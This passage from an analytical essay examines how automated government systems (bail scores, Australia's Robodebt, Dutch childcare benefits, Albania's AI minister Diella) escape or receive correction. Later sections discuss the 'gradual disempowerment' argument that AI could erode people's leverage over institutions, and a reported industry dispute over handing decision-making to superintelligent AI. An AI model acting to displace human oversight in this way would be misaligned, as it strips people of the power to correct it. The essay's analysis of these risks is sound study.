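The recommendations may have slightly weakened judges' incentive to detain. Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases where judges received an explicit recommendation with cases where they did not. Recommending release made judges more lenient, apart from any information in the score. Her explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can expect less blame if something goes wrong. If she is right, an algorithm can change judges' incentives through that effect alone.

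The other reading is that judges notice things a checklist omits, such as a threat the defendant made to a witness that morning. Someone who believes in tacit knowledge should expect some overrides to improve decisions, and a rule against overrides would stop judges from using that knowledge.

The two readings lead to different predictions about which defendants judges will jail against the score's recommendation. Imagine 100 defendants whom the score recommends releasing, 10 of whom will miss their court date. A judge jails 20 of them. If the judge is effectively picking at random, those 20 will include about two of the 10, and the other 18 or so would have come to court. If the judge has useful private information, the 20 might include eight of the 10.

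*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports a test of this kind in another court system. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. Those judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to dramatic recent events.

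So the sabotage reading fits most judges' overrides better, at least in that court, though "sabotage" suggests more intention than anybody has shown. Banning overrides would probably have improved the average decision but made the best judges' decisions worse. An agency that can tell the two kinds of judge apart would do better to let the good ones keep more freedom. To tell them apart, it has to record every override from the first day, along with the reason and the outcome. It should also keep measuring the system's effects after the first year, because an evaluation of Kentucky's law that stopped after six months would have shown a much larger change than the one that lasted.

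### If agents replace the staff

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology's capabilities. OGAS and Kentucky both fit this view. Better computers would not have made Starovsky share the statistical agency's data, and Kentucky judges would still have feared headlines if they had been given a better checklist.

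The opposing view is that these examples are about human staff, and that organisations will soon need far fewer of them. The Cosmos Institute, which disagrees, lists among the optimists' arguments that AI could replace the people whose limitations caused the problem. An AI agent that processes benefit claims has no career to protect and won't return to how things were done in 2010 unless its instructions or training lead it to. If Kentucky had let software make the decision, no judges would have been involved, so the effect could not have faded through their return to old habits.

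England's exam algorithm set grades without an official deciding each case, so the resistance came from pupils and parents after they had seen the grades. Removing the staff seems to make a system's effects faster and more complete, including the ones nobody wanted.

However, the people who stopped OGAS were heads of ministries, not clerks, and the government needed their consent to install anything. An agent that can do a statistician's work doesn't replace the head of the statistical agency, who will decide which agents to buy and what data they can access. Each Soviet ministry built its own computer system, and a modern ministry could just as easily deploy its own agents and tell them not to share its data.

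Capable agents could still weaken officials like these by making them easier to work around. Glushkov needed Starovsky's figures because only the statistical agency had the staff to collect them. A finance ministry with enough agents could gather much of the same information from invoices and tax records, so a statistical agency that refused to share its data would have less bargaining power. The finance ministry would then decide what to collect and who else could see it.

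## Keeping the objective open to correction

Officials who obstruct a central system are sometimes the ones who notice that it is doing harm. If software takes over their work, somebody else has to notice when the objective is wrong and have the power to change it. An agency's performance figures may not reveal the problem, because a system can score well on the wrong objective. In Australia, a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits counted money from false debts as savings, and it ran for more than four years.

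### An average that created debts

The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began in about July 2015. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the government worked from tax records that covered longer periods. The Federal Court judge Beach explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that the program spread the income in those records evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who didn't provide enough information owed a debt.

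Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. A shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. The worker then spends the other half unemployed, correctly reports no income and receives 13 payments.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $550 | $125 |
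| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,150 | $1,625 |

The worker received $7,150, so the program would demand $5,525 back, although the worker owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings but gives wrong results for people who move in and out of jobs, who are especially likely to claim unemployment benefit.

Disproving a debt could be difficult because some people needed payslips more than five years old. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

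None of this involved machine learning. The department had already used averaging in some cases, though not as the main basis for debts on this scale. Automation let it demand money from hundreds of thousands of people without its staff first finding out what each had earned.

### How the warnings disappeared

The scheme's objective came from the budget. In May 2015 the government adopted a package of welfare measures that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later examined the scheme. Its head, Catherine Holmes, described the lengths public servants went to to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings", in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

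Government lawyers had spotted the problem before the scheme started. The legal magazine LSJ reports that in November 2014 the Department of Social Services, responsible for welfare policy, received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the law would have to change. But by 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

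The commission found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had changed. Morrison rejected the criticism. Whoever was to blame, other ministers could not have found the flaw by reading the proposal.

According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

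### Winning an appeal without changing the rule

A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but each ruling settled only one person's case, so the department could cancel that debt and keep using the same rule on everyone else.

This made false debts profitable even when everyone who appealed won. Suppose the department sends out 100 false demands for $4,000 each. Five people appeal successfully, 60 pay and the rest do neither. The department collects $240,000, and the five appeals only cancel debts that nobody owed. Each successful appeal would have to cost the department $48,000 to offset the gain. Medicare's WISeR contractors face a similarly weak penalty when a patient overturns a refusal.

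Outside scrutiny failed too. The commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had shaped a report by the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government. It also found that Alan Tudge, the minister in charge of the scheme from 2016, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. In the commission's view, it was apparent by the start of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

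Court cases finally ended it. In November 2019 lawyers began a class action on behalf of everyone affected, and the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. In 2020 it agreed to repay the $751 million and add $112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation.

An election then led to a second correction. Labor had promised the royal commission in its campaign before taking office in 2022, as the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records. The commission published thousands of documents, many of which the lawyers in the class action had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement worth up to $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation.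 The final payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

The government therefore had to refund everything it had collected through these debts and pay up to $660.5 million more. Robodebt failed to save money. But these costs came years after officials had received credit for the projected savings, so the expense would have done little to discourage them at the time.

### When the courts support the rule

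In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, appeals failed for a different reason. The tax authority used a learning model to choose which claims to check, but much of the damage came from how officials and judges read the law. A parent who received €10,000 and could not prove payment of a small personal contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

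Some of the best-known victims had lost their benefits in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised their treatment in 2017, and journalists and a few persistent members of parliament then forced the release of more information. A parliamentary committee published its findings, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. The government resigned the next month, more than six years after those victims lost their benefits. The court had taken about five years to change its position.

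Replacing the software would not have fixed either scheme, because in Australia the department ignored tribunals' decisions and in the Netherlands judges upheld the rule.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. He promised it would take over decisions on public tenders and make them "100% incorruptible", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

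There is no evidence that Diella has decided any tenders. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. A month after its promotion, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no sign that it made real decisions. The presidential decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella as a member and made Rama responsible for its operation.

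The state information agency, AKSHI, built the chatbot with Microsoft and reports directly to Rama, according to the journalist Anliker. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) states that AKSHI's director and deputy director were among eight people subject to restrictions in a corruption investigation in December 2025. Prosecutors suspect officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes.

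IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had charged both officials and ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but had not indicted anyone. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The case was still active on 21 September, when Albanian Insider Agency's *Dosja “AKSHI”/ Apeli vendos nesër për Ergys Agasin* (2026) reported that a court was due to rule the next day on restrictions on another suspect.

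Nobody has proved the allegations, but they point to a weakness in the plan. If an official edited a tender to require five years' experience with a product that only one company uses, an AI could score every bid impartially and still choose that company. Someone would have to check who had written the requirements, and an agency under the prime minister is badly placed to do that if the order to write them came from above.

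In November 2026 Albania's public broadcaster was still calling Diella a minister (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*), but Diella's planned role had become more modest. Rama said in a speech that the government was ready to start building a new procurement system (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). Diella would gather information about bidders from more than 40 public registers and help draft requirements and assess bids. The government now says people will make the decisions.

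Rama also said that contracts negotiated without an open call had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If those figures are right, nearly all of the drop came before Diella was a minister. A special anti-corruption prosecution service investigated AKSHI, which is better evidence for the value of independent prosecutors than for the value of AI ministers.

### Rulers who need fewer people

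Robodebt's designers still had to worry about courts and voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken this kind of pressure across a whole society, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

They start from two ways people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting or refusing to buy a product. The other is being needed. Governments rely on people to earn taxable income and carry out orders, so a government that treats them badly enough eventually harms itself. This limited even the worst governments of the past. If AI can do most of the work, rulers lose much of that reason to treat people well.

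Suppose a government gets 60 of every 100 coins of its revenue from taxes on wages. A policy that damages people's health and cuts wages by a tenth costs it 6 coins. If AI does most of the work and taxes on wages supply only 5 of every 100 coins, the same damage costs the government half a coin.

Clerks can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, but software might not do either. Central ownership can already give local managers less reason to learn about their customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in any skill that AI looks likely to replace.

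Anyone who wants to resist also faces competition. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and the winner can spend its profits lobbying against restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people would necessarily manage to stop the process even if they saw it happening.

The evidence for this forecast is indirect. Robodebt gives it some support, because the scheme targeted people who had needed state benefits and whose complaints ministers found easy to dismiss. But the department needed many human staff at the time, and this did not protect anyone. Some staff objected, while others helped hide the objections.

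### Reasons to expect resistance

Elections are the best reply to the argument about taxes, because a vote counts the same however much tax the voter pays. Retired people earn little from work, yet politicians in many democracies compete hard for their support. Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Many have unresponsive governments, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that the institutions a country has before its government's revenue stops depending on workers matter a lot.

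Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that forecasts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the conflict and organised opposition that usually accompany a major technology. People may react strongly to what they expect AI to do well before it does it, which could slow or reverse its adoption.

That is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Jedlička uses historical cases to illustrate his mechanisms, not to estimate how often resistance succeeds. Both sides could accept that Australians resisted Robodebt, but they would disagree about whether resistance would still work if the government needed the people resisting less and had better tools for influencing them.

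Courts can protect people who have little economic power, as the class action did. But they need a law to apply and a government that obeys them. A legislature could have made averaging lawful, and Robodebt's victims would then have lost their strongest argument.

Competing systems could help too. A claimant with a capable AI assistant might have found the averaging error in minutes and drafted an appeal. The effect of competition depends partly on who chooses the system. If patients can choose between two clinics that use different software, the clinics have a reason to treat them well. But a ministry might choose software because it promises the biggest savings, in which case competition may favour the system that is hardest on claimants.

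AI companies also disagree about how much decision-making to hand over to AI. On 25 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, though Axios stood by its report. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting it govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car.

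Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply to a central optimiser. Calculating a person's fortnightly income is part of governing when the result determines whether they owe the state thousands of dollars and they have to prove it wrong, even though the calculation sounds like a task.

### What has actually corrected a system

| System | What led to the correction | Approximate time from first harm |
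|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades | Public reaction to results that everyone received at once | 4 days |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | The city's measurements in a live pilot | Less than a year |
| Robodebt | A court challenge after years of individual appeals | 4 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Press and parliamentary pressure, then a change in case law | 5 years |

Four cases are too few to isolate a cause, but the differences between them suggest possible causes. England's pupils could compare their results on the same day, and universities were about to fill their places. Robodebt's victims received separate letters over several years, and many probably assumed the mistake was their own. Amsterdam had set up its pilot to test whether the model worked, and could end it without admitting to years of unlawful decisions.

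Publishing a rule helps people object, but it doesn't oblige anyone to listen. WISeR's payment rule is public and still in force. Critics were attacking Robodebt heavily by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme.

Remedies that people have to ask for also miss many of the people they are meant to help. About 116,000 people had registered for the second Robodebt settlement when the court considered it, equal to roughly a quarter of the 433,000 who had received unlawful demands. Some of the others may have decided that a small payment was not worth the trouble. But one objector pointed out that many victims were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to register, which the first settlement had not required.

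Independent audits have the best measured results when auditors get data that the agency did not select. Health records revealed the hospital algorithm's bias, for example, and satellite readings exposed China's false pollution reports. The Australian Ombudsman, by contrast, relied on information from departments that had something to hide.

Automation could make correction easier. When a thousand officials each use their own judgement, it is hard to find every case that involved the same mistake. A program applies its rule consistently, so an agency that keeps proper records can list everyone affected and recalculate their cases. The law could require this whenever a tribunal rejects a rule. In the example of the 100 false demands, the first successful appeal would then cancel all of them, and the department would gain nothing by waiting for the other 99 people to complain.

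An agency can also look for mistakes before anyone appeals. It could draw 50 proposed debts at random and get the real payslips from employers. If one debt in ten were false, the sample would include five false debts on average, and the chance of finding none would be 0.5%. The checkers should work outside the agency, and their budget should not depend on the savings. They also need the power to stop new demands until the agency fixes the rule, because Robodebt's officials had plenty of evidence of mistakes by early 2017 and kept sending the letters.
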